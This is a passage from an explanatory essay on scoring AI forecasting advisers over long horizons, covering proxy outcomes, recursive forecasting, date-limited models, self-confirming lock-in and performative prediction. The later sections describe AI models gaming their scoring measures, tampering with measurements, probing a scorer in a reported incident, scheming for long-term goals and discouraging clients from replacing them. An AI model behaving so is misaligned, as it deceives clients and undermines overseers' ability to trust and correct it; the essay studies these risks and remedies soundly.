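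Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Quick scores, such as those FutureWorld gets from next-day questions, therefore can't simply replace scores based on long-term outcomes. Short-range skill may still be useful over longer periods, since nobody yet knows who was right about 2100.

### Using an early result

A company can judge a three-year decision by a one-year result if it knows how the two are related. Medical researchers do this when they measure blood pressure instead of waiting for heart attacks. The economist Susan Athey and colleagues developed a version called the surrogate index, which combines several early results into one prediction of the long-term result.

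Suppose past records show that 60% of new units with many repeat customers in their first year broke even within three years, compared with 20% of the rest. In a new round of market entries, 70% of the units with a local partner have a strong first year, against 50% of those that entered alone. The index predicts the following break-even rates:

with a partner: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 48%

alone: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 40%.

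After one year, having a partner seems to add 8 percentage points. That holds only if the partner affects break-even solely through the early result. If partners also demand a larger share of the profit from the second year, perhaps only 45% of the entries with a partner that start strongly will break even. The true rate with a partner is then 0.7 × 0.45 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 37.5%, and entering alone was the better choice. Including the terms of the partnership in the index would have shown this, which is why the index should use several early results. The estimate also depends on the records still applying, and they may not if customers have become less loyal since.

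The company can score its adviser against the index as well. Write I for the index once the first-year results are in. If I equals the adviser's true belief q on average, the expected Brier penalty for a forecast of p is

(p − q)² + Var(I),

where Var(I) is the variance of the index, so honesty still gives the best expected score. For units that entered alone, the index is 0.6 half the time and 0.2 the other half, which gives a variance of 0.04. The final yes-or-no result has a variance of 0.24. With less noise, the company needs only about a sixth as many questions to tell two advisers apart. To detect an error of 10 percentage points, that means about 125 questions in place of 750.

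If the index is wrong, though, the adviser scores best by making the same mistake. An adviser that correctly foresees the partners' demands would score worse than one that has read only the old records. Managers who know which figure is used for scoring may also find ways to inflate it.

### Predicting the next forecast

An adviser can also get an early score by predicting its own next forecast. Arun proposed this in *Recursive forecasting*, an April 2026 post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The method is meant for a model that pursues only rewards it receives soon after answering. Developers can reward such a model for accuracy on questions that resolve within a month. On questions that take longer, they may have had to reward whatever looked convincing at the time, so the model may write polished forecasts without aiming for accuracy, even if it could forecast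 accurately.

Arun's example is a presidential election on 7 November 2032. In August, the developers don't ask the model who will win. They ask what it will predict in September, when they will ask what it will predict in October. Only the October model forecasts the election itself. With made-up probabilities for one candidate, the scores might look like this:

| Date | What the model predicts | Forecast | Compared with | Brier penalty |
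|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Its September forecast | 55% | 60% | 0.0025 |
| 7 September | Its October forecast | 60% | 70% | 0.01 |
| 7 October | The election | 70% | The candidate wins | 0.09 |

The October model gets its best expected score by reporting its true estimate, because it is scored against the real result. The September model is scored against the October forecast, so if it gives equal odds to that forecast being 50% or 70%, its best answer is 60%. That is also its true estimate for the election, since a forecaster who expects to raise an estimate later should raise it now. The same reasoning applies to the August model.

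This closely resembles temporal difference learning, an established form of reinforcement learning that adjusts each estimate towards the next one. Its rule is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

V(s) is the August forecast, V(s′) is the September forecast and α is the learning rate. The real result provides no reward between the two forecasts, so r is 0, and later results count in full, so γ is 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, September's 60% would move the August forecast from 55% to 55.5%. Temporal difference learning uses such updates to make a model better at forecasting, but Arun mainly wants to give a reason to forecast well to a model that already can. He thinks explaining the scheme to the model might work fairly well even before any training.

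A company could turn its three-year forecast into a chain of twelve quarterly ones and get the first score after three months. When it replaces the model, it could continue the chain by having each model predict its successor's forecast.

Arun points out that without a real result at the end, a model could predict anything and still score well, as long as its later forecasts agreed. An adviser that answers 40% every quarter gets eleven perfect scores before the company learns whether the unit broke even, and those scores mean very little if the company abandons the exercise in 2029.

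Bias can also build up along the chain. If each forecast adds 2 points of optimism to the one it predicts, twelve links turn an unbiased 40% into 64%. Arun expects training to correct this, because each biased forecast is penalized for differing from the next one. A company could also spot the problem before 2030, because the biased forecasts would fall by an average of 2 points a quarter, while unbiased ones would move up and down as news arrives.

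For the method to work, the model must believe that the developers will score it as promised. If it thinks the exercise is only a test, it may go back to writing whatever looks good. Developers must also keep control of the rewards until the last step and avoid questions whose answers the forecast could change. Arun describes no experiment, so the case for the method rests on the argument about incentives.

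### Testing on the past

If a model has read nothing written after a certain date, its forecasts can be checked immediately against what happened later. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) presents this as one way around a shortage of training data, which it expects to be plentiful for forecasts of the next day, more limited for forecasts of up to a year, and absent for anything longer. Ideally, someone would train a capable model on texts that stop 3, 30 or even 300 years ago. Researchers could then find out which kinds of reasoning work well over long periods and use them with current models.

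Some models of this kind already exist. In the debate published by Chatterji and colleagues, Teppo Felin describes Ranke-4B, a set of language models that a University of Zurich team trained on old books and newspapers, with cutoff dates ranging from 1913 to 1946. Felin regards such models as a practical version of his thought experiment about Galileo, because their predictions can't draw on knowledge of later events.

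For the market-entry decision, researchers could take a model whose training data ends in 2015 and ask it about 500 companies that entered foreign markets over the next two years. Half of the questions might ask only for the probability of success, and the other half might first ask for reasons the entry could fail. Because the outcomes are already known, the company making the decision would learn within days which approach gave better three-year forecasts. It could then use that approach with later models when the current one is replaced.

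The main danger is leakage. Suppose a model has an average Brier score of 0.20, but its training texts contain the answers to one question in ten. If it gets those questions exactly right, its score falls to 0.18, about the same improvement as retraining produced in some of the earlier experiments. Forethought suggests dating web pages by checking older copies of the internet, reading the pages' own date records or asking a model to guess. Mistaking an old page for a new one is fairly harmless, because the model just has a little less to read, but mistaking a new page for an old one can give away the answer.

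A date limit also makes the model weaker, because less text survives from earlier periods. Researchers could fill the gap with text written by a modern model, but that text might contain modern knowledge. Developers could also train a model on texts in date order and save a copy at each stage, which would produce models for many periods. Forethought wants smaller trials first, because developers would have to commit to date order before an expensive training run, and nobody knows whether it would harm the model.

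Even if a model has no information from after its cutoff date, the people choosing its questions know what happened next. They may ask a model trained only on text from before 1914 about a European war because they know one began that year. Many outcomes also share a cause, so 500 forecasts of European business made in 1913 would largely test whether the model expected the war. Strategies that worked for companies in that period also may not work today.

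### Asking what other forecasters will say

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting what other good forecasters will say. In a simple version, two panels consider the same question without contact, and each person is scored on how closely they predict the other panel's median. The organisers can calculate the scores the same day. If everyone expects the others to be honest and well informed, the truth is the natural target, because both panels can reason towards it separately.

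The weakness is that forecasters can agree and still be wrong. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, superforecasters had put the probability of this happening by then at 2.3%, and subject experts had put it at 8.6%. The squared difference between the two forecasts is only 0.004, but their Brier scores against the actual result are 0.95 and 0.84, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

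Reciprocal scoring can also discourage people from sharing what only they know. If an adviser has good reason to put the chance of break-even at 20% but expects the other panel to say 45%, it scores best by saying 45%. The board would then lose the information it most needs. Felin's criticism of averaging opinions applies especially here, because a company with an unusual theory of its market can expect most good forecasters to disagree with it.

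This problem is worse with language models trained on much the same texts. Two copies of one model would agree almost perfectly even if their answers were wrong. A company that uses the method should choose models with different training or give them different information. It should also check on past questions whether the models' agreement correlates with accuracy.

### Letting a later model grade the advice

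A last proposal is to have a stronger model grade today's advice in perhaps ten years. The client records the advice now and agrees on a rule for choosing the grader, such as using the most trusted model available in 2036. Meanwhile, forecasting systems predict the grade, which gives the client a provisional score immediately.

A grade could reflect things that a profit figure doesn't, such as the options the company rejected and whether a failure came from bad advice or bad luck. A grader in 2036 might notice that the adviser ignored an obvious risk in 2027 but was lucky that it did no harm. The grader could also compare the case with thousands of others that finished in the meantime.

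But the grade would still be an opinion. The grader would know how things turned out, and might show the same outcome bias as the students who rated the surgeon's decision. Hiding the company's name and results might help, though a model trained on ten years of business news could probably still recognise a large acquisition. Models may also give higher grades to advice that sounds like their own. If the grader and the adviser come from the same developer, both could overlook the same problem, and flawed advice could get a high grade.

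An adviser that expects a future model to grade its advice has a reason to write what it thinks will score well. The client can test the grader by having it rate old strategies from companies it can't identify, then checking whether the higher-rated ones did better. This test would catch a grader with no judgement, but it wouldn't show that the grader is right about rejected options.

### Choosing a remedy

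These methods measure different things, and researchers have tried some much more than others.

| Method | First score on a three-year question | What it measures | Main source of error | How far people have tried it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Three years | The real outcome | Few results, about a model no longer in use | Tetlock's forecasts ran for up to 25 years |
| Proxy outcomes | Months to a year | An early result | Effects that bypass the early result | In use in medicine and economics |
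| Recursive forecasting | One step, such as three months | Agreement with the next forecast | Bias that builds up along the chain | A proposal, based on an established training method |
| Date-limited models | Days, once the model exists | A way of forecasting, on past events | Leakage, and changes in the world since | Models exist, but using them as a laboratory for strategy is a proposal |
| Reciprocal scoring | Days | Agreement with other forecasters | Errors that everyone shares | Tried with human forecasters |
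| Grading by later models | Years, with a predicted grade at once | A stronger model's opinion | Hindsight and shared blind spots | A proposal |

For a company considering a foreign market, proxy outcomes are probably the best place to start, because they come from real customers and the company collects most of the figures anyway. In 2027, it should write down which early results it will use and how much each will count, since managers who choose them later can pick the ones that look good. Date-limited models suit a developer or a university better than a single company, because training one is expensive and many clients could use the findings.

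In the debate, Felipe Csaszar advises using AI where feedback is quick and results are verifiable, and keeping humans in charge where stakes are high and feedback is weak. That is sensible while nobody knows how good the models are. But the humans have to wait for the same results, and their long-range judgement may never have been properly tested either.

Companies should therefore keep recording real outcomes even for models they stopped using years ago. A proxy needs past cases that someone followed to the end, and a chain of forecasts has to end in a real outcome. A company that still has its 2027 file when the result arrives in 2030 can check whether the first-year figures pointed in the right direction and decide how far to trust such figures for the next entry.

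## Can the feedback loop confirm its own errors?

An adviser can be well calibrated and still mislead its client for years, because the client sees results only for the options the client chose. A forecast can also look accurate because it helped cause the outcome it predicted, and rewarding people and models for a score can lead them to raise the score instead of improving the business. Most of the evidence for these problems and their remedies comes from mathematical models and small simulations.

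### Right about everything except the better option

Neshenko and Ryall (2026), in *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, model an industry in which every company leaves its strategy to its own AI agent. Each agent has a catalogue of possibly billions of business models. In every period it forecasts how each would do, picks the one with the highest expected profit over a fixed number of periods, and observes the result. It then gives more weight to the theories that predicted this result well. It never learns what the other business models would have earned.

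Neshenko and Ryall make assumptions that favour the AI: the catalogues are finite, the link between the companies' choices and their results never changes, and each agent starts with a list of theories that includes a correct one. They prove that the market then reaches a self-confirming equilibrium within a finite time. Each agent forecasts the results of its own choice almost exactly, and that choice is the best according to its forecasts. But its forecasts about untried options can stay wrong, because no result contradicts them.

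A single unlucky result can be enough for the feedback loop to confirm its own error. Suppose market entries with a local partner succeed 50% of the time and entries alone succeed 60%, but the AI adviser has neither figure. It starts with one assumed success and one assumed failure for each option, adds real results as they arrive, and recommends the option with the higher estimated success rate. The company's first entry alone fails, and its first entry with a partner succeeds.

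| | With a partner | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of success | 50% | 60% |
| Estimate at the start | 50% | 50% |
| Estimate after one entry of each kind | 67% | 33% |
| Estimate after 100 more entries with a partner, half of them successful | 50% | 33% |

The adviser now forecasts the company's entries almost perfectly, yet each entry is 10 percentage points less likely to succeed than if the company entered alone. The company would try entering alone again only if a run of failures pushed the estimated success rate with a partner below 33%. After the first two entries, the chance of that ever happening is about 15%.

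If the adviser had instead overrated entering alone, the company would have done so repeatedly, and the results would have corrected the error. The feedback loop therefore corrects excessive optimism about an option, but it can leave excessive pessimism in place indefinitely.

Lock-in can also be profitable. In Neshenko and Ryall's example, two identical companies choose between low, medium and high output, and prices fall as total output rises. At the start, each agent expects profits of 837, 778 and 534 from the three levels. Both choose low output and earn about 1,013 each, leaving aside random errors in the prices they observe. Either company would earn 1,125 by switching to medium output while the other stayed low, but neither agent tries it. If both switched, each would earn only 900. The error therefore makes both companies richer, as a cartel would, although the agents never communicate.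 Their customers pay 55 per unit instead of 40.

A board would find this hard to notice. Neshenko and Ryall suggest looking for accurate forecasts, choices that fit those forecasts, and a long period in which the company rarely adopts a business model it hasn't used before. But an excellent adviser would also produce accurate forecasts and sensible choices, and the lack of new business models could mean that the company has already found the best one. New products don't show that a company is trying new business models, since it can launch a product every year without changing its business model.

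### Why managers may leave a comfortable error alone

In the model, only a human manager can add a business model that an agent's catalogue lacks. This restarts the learning, and the market eventually settles into a new self-confirming equilibrium, which may be better. The manager searches for a new business model only if

ηδᵈ(2ω − 1)s / (1 − δ) > K + φ + η(1 − δᵈ)V.

η is the chance that the search succeeds, s is the yearly saving it would bring, d is the number of years the market takes to settle again, and δ is the value today of a euro next year. ω is the chance that the market returns to its profitable state. K is the cost of the search, φ is the expected loss from rivals' reactions, and V is the value of carrying on as before.

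Suppose the search has a 50% chance of success and would save €3 million a year, starting after two years. Let δ be 0.9, ω be 80%, and K and φ together be €1 million. The left side is then €7.29 million. If the existing strategy is worth €50 million, the right side is €5.75 million and the manager searches. If it is worth €100 million, the right side is €10.5 million and the manager does not search, so a manager has less reason to look for a better strategy when the existing one is worth more.

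The formula may even make searching look too attractive. It caps the cost of a price war at the value of the lost savings, but Neshenko and Ryall describe profits falling almost to zero.

The special role of humans is an assumption of the model. Neshenko and Ryall argue that people can sense when their list of options is incomplete and that current AI can't. Their evidence includes a 2023 study in which AI did much worse than people on the abstract puzzles of the ARC benchmark. That result is out of date. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports that the model scored 97.5% on the original version of the benchmark. However, lock-in doesn't depend on whether AI can sense missing options. In the example with local partners, entering alone was on the list from the start, and the company only had to try it again.

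The assumption that the market never changes matters more. In a real market, a recession or a new law could make the usual strategy fail and force the company to try something else. This might end the lock-in, but much of what the agent had learned would also be out of date.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A bank that considers a borrower risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce what it calls performative predictions, which influence their own outcomes. The bank's records will show that the borrower was risky, but not how much of that risk came from the higher rate.

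Suppose a product launch has a 70% chance of success if the published forecast is 50%. Each extra percentage point in the forecast adds a quarter of a point to the real chance, because retailers order more stock. If the adviser forecasts 70%, launches succeed 75% of the time. If it retrains on those results and forecasts 75%, the success rate rises to 76.25%. Further retraining brings the forecast and the success rate to about 76.7%.

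| Forecast | Real chance of success | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, ignoring the forecast's influence | 75% | 0.190 |
| 76.7%, stable | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| 90%, best score | 80% | 0.170 |

Perdomo and colleagues call a forecast stable if retraining on the results it produces would leave it unchanged. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a stable forecast as one that can't be refuted with the data it produces. A stable forecast doesn't necessarily score best. Here, the Brier score rewards exaggeration over honesty. The adviser scores best by forecasting 90%, which is 10 points too high, because the exaggeration makes success more likely and therefore easier to predict.

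If a forecast's influence on the outcome is weak and gradual enough, and the scoring formula meets certain conditions, retraining leads to a stable forecast close to the best-scoring one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that the gap between the two forecasts can be large when those conditions don't hold.

A good score can also come from a disaster. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability p of a run on a bank. Readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money, so the real probability becomes

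p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The forecast matches the real probability at 10%, 60% and 90%. The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%, so the AI scores the same whether the bank will probably survive or probably fail. By this formula, the AI would do best by announcing that a run was certain, because the real probability would then be 94.6% and the expected score only 0.054.

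Sometimes no forecast can be accurate. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example in which a government imposes social distancing if the forecast chance of many Covid cases exceeds 50%. A high forecast leads to distancing, which prevents the cases, while a low forecast leads to no distancing and many cases, so both prove wrong. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that abrupt changes like the one at 50% are common when people act once a prediction passes a threshold.

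A useful adviser can score badly when a company acts on its forecasts. Suppose it puts the chance that an important distributor will leave at 80%, so the company offers better terms and the distributor stays. The warning may have prevented the loss, but the forecast gets a Brier penalty of 0.64.

A harmful adviser can also look good. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that has been giving radiotherapy to all its end-stage cancer patients. To reduce overtreatment, it starts treating only the patients a model expects to live longest, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. Suppose that when everyone was treated, 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing tumours survived six months,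 and that without treatment only 20% of the fast-growing group do. The model now separates the two groups better than before, because its use has shortened some patients' lives.

A company could make the same mistake by cutting investment in the subsidiaries its adviser expects to do badly. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that, in the kind of case they study, a model that is well calibrated both before and after people start using it has not changed outcomes. Good calibration throughout is therefore not evidence that the advice helped.

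### When competitors ask the same model

Arun, who proposed recursive forecasting, warns about forecasts that affect the outcome they predict. In his example, several AI companies ask a forecasting system whether their competitors will keep to cautious release schedules for the next six months. It forecasts that most will speed up. Each company decides that slowing down alone would reduce its influence without making anyone safer, so it speeds up too. The forecast turns out to be accurate mainly because the companies read it.

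If the system had forecast caution, the companies might have held back, and that forecast would have been accurate too. Scores can't show which forecast would have been better for the companies or anyone else. Retraining on the results would also reward the system for predicting a race.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) observes that a company whose predictions strongly influence people can steer them towards outcomes that are more profitable for the company. A model that a whole industry consults could have this influence even if nobody intended it. Suppose a market has room for three new companies and ten ask the same model whether to enter. A forecast of profit would lead all ten to enter and lose money, while a forecast of loss would keep them all out of a market where three could have profited. A forecast that entry is profitable for up to three companies would be correct, but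 it wouldn't settle which three should enter. If the model chose them, it would be dividing a market among competitors, which competition law generally forbids.

A shared model can also let one unlucky result influence decisions across an industry. In the example with local partners, a first entry alone fails 40% of the time. If ten companies each tried it independently, at least one would almost certainly succeed, since the chance of all ten failing is about 0.01%. The others could learn from it if they could see its results. If all ten rely on one model with one shared record, a single early failure could deter them all.

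### Pressure on the measure

A forecast can change the outcome it predicts, while a reward tied to a measure can change how well that measure reflects the outcome. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) cautions against treating performative prediction as another name for Goodhart's law. The two problems need different remedies. More careful measurement can help when managers inflate a sales figure, but it won't prevent a bank run set off by a forecast that the bank will fail.

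In the earlier example of repeat customers, 60% of the units with a strong first year later broke even, against 20% of the rest. If half of all units start strongly, the early figures correctly predict that 40% will break even. The company then pays bonuses for repeat customers, and half of the weak units use discounts to attract them. Now 75% of units seem to start strongly, and the predicted break-even rate rises to 50%. The real rate is still 40%, or lower if the discounts are expensive. An adviser that learns from the early figures would conclude that discounts work.

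A model can exploit a measure in the same way. Arun imagines asking an AI which method of checking AI systems for hidden bad aims will prove most effective. The developers score its answer by testing the method on models they have deliberately given such aims. This scoring rewards the AI for recommending a method that does well on the test models, even if the method would miss such aims in a real system.

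If a model can also act, it may be able to change the measurements directly. Arun compares this to a thief who steals a diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the security camera. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that AI agents in a real security incident seemed to be acting mainly to understand how their scorer worked.

Arun points out that if a model expects other AI systems to control its rewards later, it may forecast whatever those systems would reward. A company can create the same incentive without an AI takeover. If the director who championed an acquisition will decide in 2030 whether it succeeded, an adviser has a reason to forecast the director's verdict instead of the acquisition's real value.

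### Could distant rewards create distant goals?

Rewarding a model for results years away could affect the goals it acquires. In his report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith examines whether AI systems might behave well during training in order to gain power later. He distinguishes the consequences that training directly pressures a model to care about from those it doesn't. If training ends after six months, no reward can depend on later events, so a model loses no reward by ignoring them.

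If a developer rewards a model for a client's profit three years later, training can directly favour planning that far ahead. The model might then try to influence events in the meantime, for example by discouraging the client from replacing it. A model whose goals extend only a month ahead has less reason to do that.

Carlsmith also explains why short-term rewards may not prevent the problem. A model trained to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes could learn the goal of maximizing gold coins over all time, because both goals may earn the same reward during training. Or a company might immediately reward a model for whatever seems likely to raise the company's long-term profit. If the company judges this well enough, the model that earns the most reward may be one that pursues long-term profit. Early rewards based on proxy outcomes could therefore also encourage long-term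 goals.

Developers may also misjudge how far ahead their training encourages a model to look. Carlsmith describes an experiment by Krueger and colleagues in which a simple agent could take one point each day or give ten points to the next day's agent. The training method, Q-learning, was set to ignore rewards on later days. Three of the five agents shown learned to take the point, but two learned to give the points away almost 90% of the time.

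The outcome that determines the reward matters as much as the delay. A date-limited model forecasting events that are already over cannot change the answers, so this training rewards knowledge about distant events without rewarding attempts to influence them. Rewarding a model for the eventual success of advice that a client follows encourages both knowledge and influence. The case for concern still rests on reasoning and on experiments with very simple agents. It is a reason to prefer past events for training, but not proof that long-term rewards would produce a dangerous adviser.

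### Ways to interrupt the loop

Deliberate exploration is the most direct remedy for lock-in. It resembles the randomised choice that gives advisers a reason to be honest, but its aim is to learn about a neglected option. In the example with local partners, the company could enter every tenth market without one. If results matched the true rates, the estimate for entering alone would take more than five further attempts to overtake the 50% for partners, or more than fifty entries in all. If the low estimate had been right, each of those attempts would have been 17 percentage points less likely to succeed than an entry with a partner. Proofs and simulations support exploration, but a company that enters one market a year can't explore this way.

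Neshenko and Ryall recommend separating the AI's frequent updates from occasional management reviews of which options and measures it should consider. They suggest triggering a review when forecasts repeatedly miss. That would detect a change in the market, but forecasts don't miss in a self-confirming equilibrium, so the company should also hold reviews on fixed dates. This advice comes from their model, and they haven't tested it in companies.

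Keeping forecasts from the people who could act on them prevents those people from making the forecasts come true or proving them wrong, but it also means the forecasts can't help anyone decide. As a compromise, a company could collect twenty forecasts and seal five, chosen at random, until their outcomes are known. The sealed forecasts would show how accurate the adviser is when nobody reacts to it, but only for questions where the company can do without the advice. Boeken and colleagues cite Covid forecasters who instead kept to short periods, during which new policies would hardly change the numbers, but that approach wouldn't help with a three-year decision.

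Conditional forecasts keep the advice usable. In the Covid example, "many cases without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever the government decides. Boeken and colleagues prove that a correct conditional forecast exists if the forecast affects the outcome only by influencing the condition. An AI company could ask what its competitors will do if it publicly keeps to a cautious schedule. But if the competitors also read the forecast, it can affect them directly, and the proof no longer applies. Ordinary scoring rules can also reward dishonesty, so the company needs one of the special formulas for scoring advice.

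Outsiders can check outcomes so that managers or models don't mark their own work. Mandel and Barnes's study of Canadian intelligence forecasts used outside experts, which shows that this is feasible. The company has to pay the outsiders and show them confidential records. They can detect a false sales figure, but they can't tell whether a strategy nobody tried would have worked better.

Using several independent models can expose one model's blind spots, and making them compete can remove the incentive to steer the client. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) studies advisers who compete for accuracy, so that one's gain is the other's loss. For example, each could receive its own score minus the other's. An adviser then gains nothing by steering the client towards a predictable failure, because its competitor can predict the failure too. The paper proves that this competition removes the incentive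 to influence the client's choice. In a small experiment, models trained this way also stopped steering sooner and more completely than models that were simply no longer rewarded for it. But an adviser that knows much more than its competitor about one option could still gain if the client chose that option. Running several models also costs more, and models trained on the same texts may share the errors that the client hopes to find.

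Finally, a company can use one system to forecast and another to act, with no shared control over the accounts or the scores. The forecaster then has fewer ways to tamper with results. Arun warns that using an AI only for forecasts may severely limit its usefulness, and he reports no test of the idea. Separation also doesn't stop a forecast from influencing its readers. The newspaper's AI caused a bank run just by publishing a probability.
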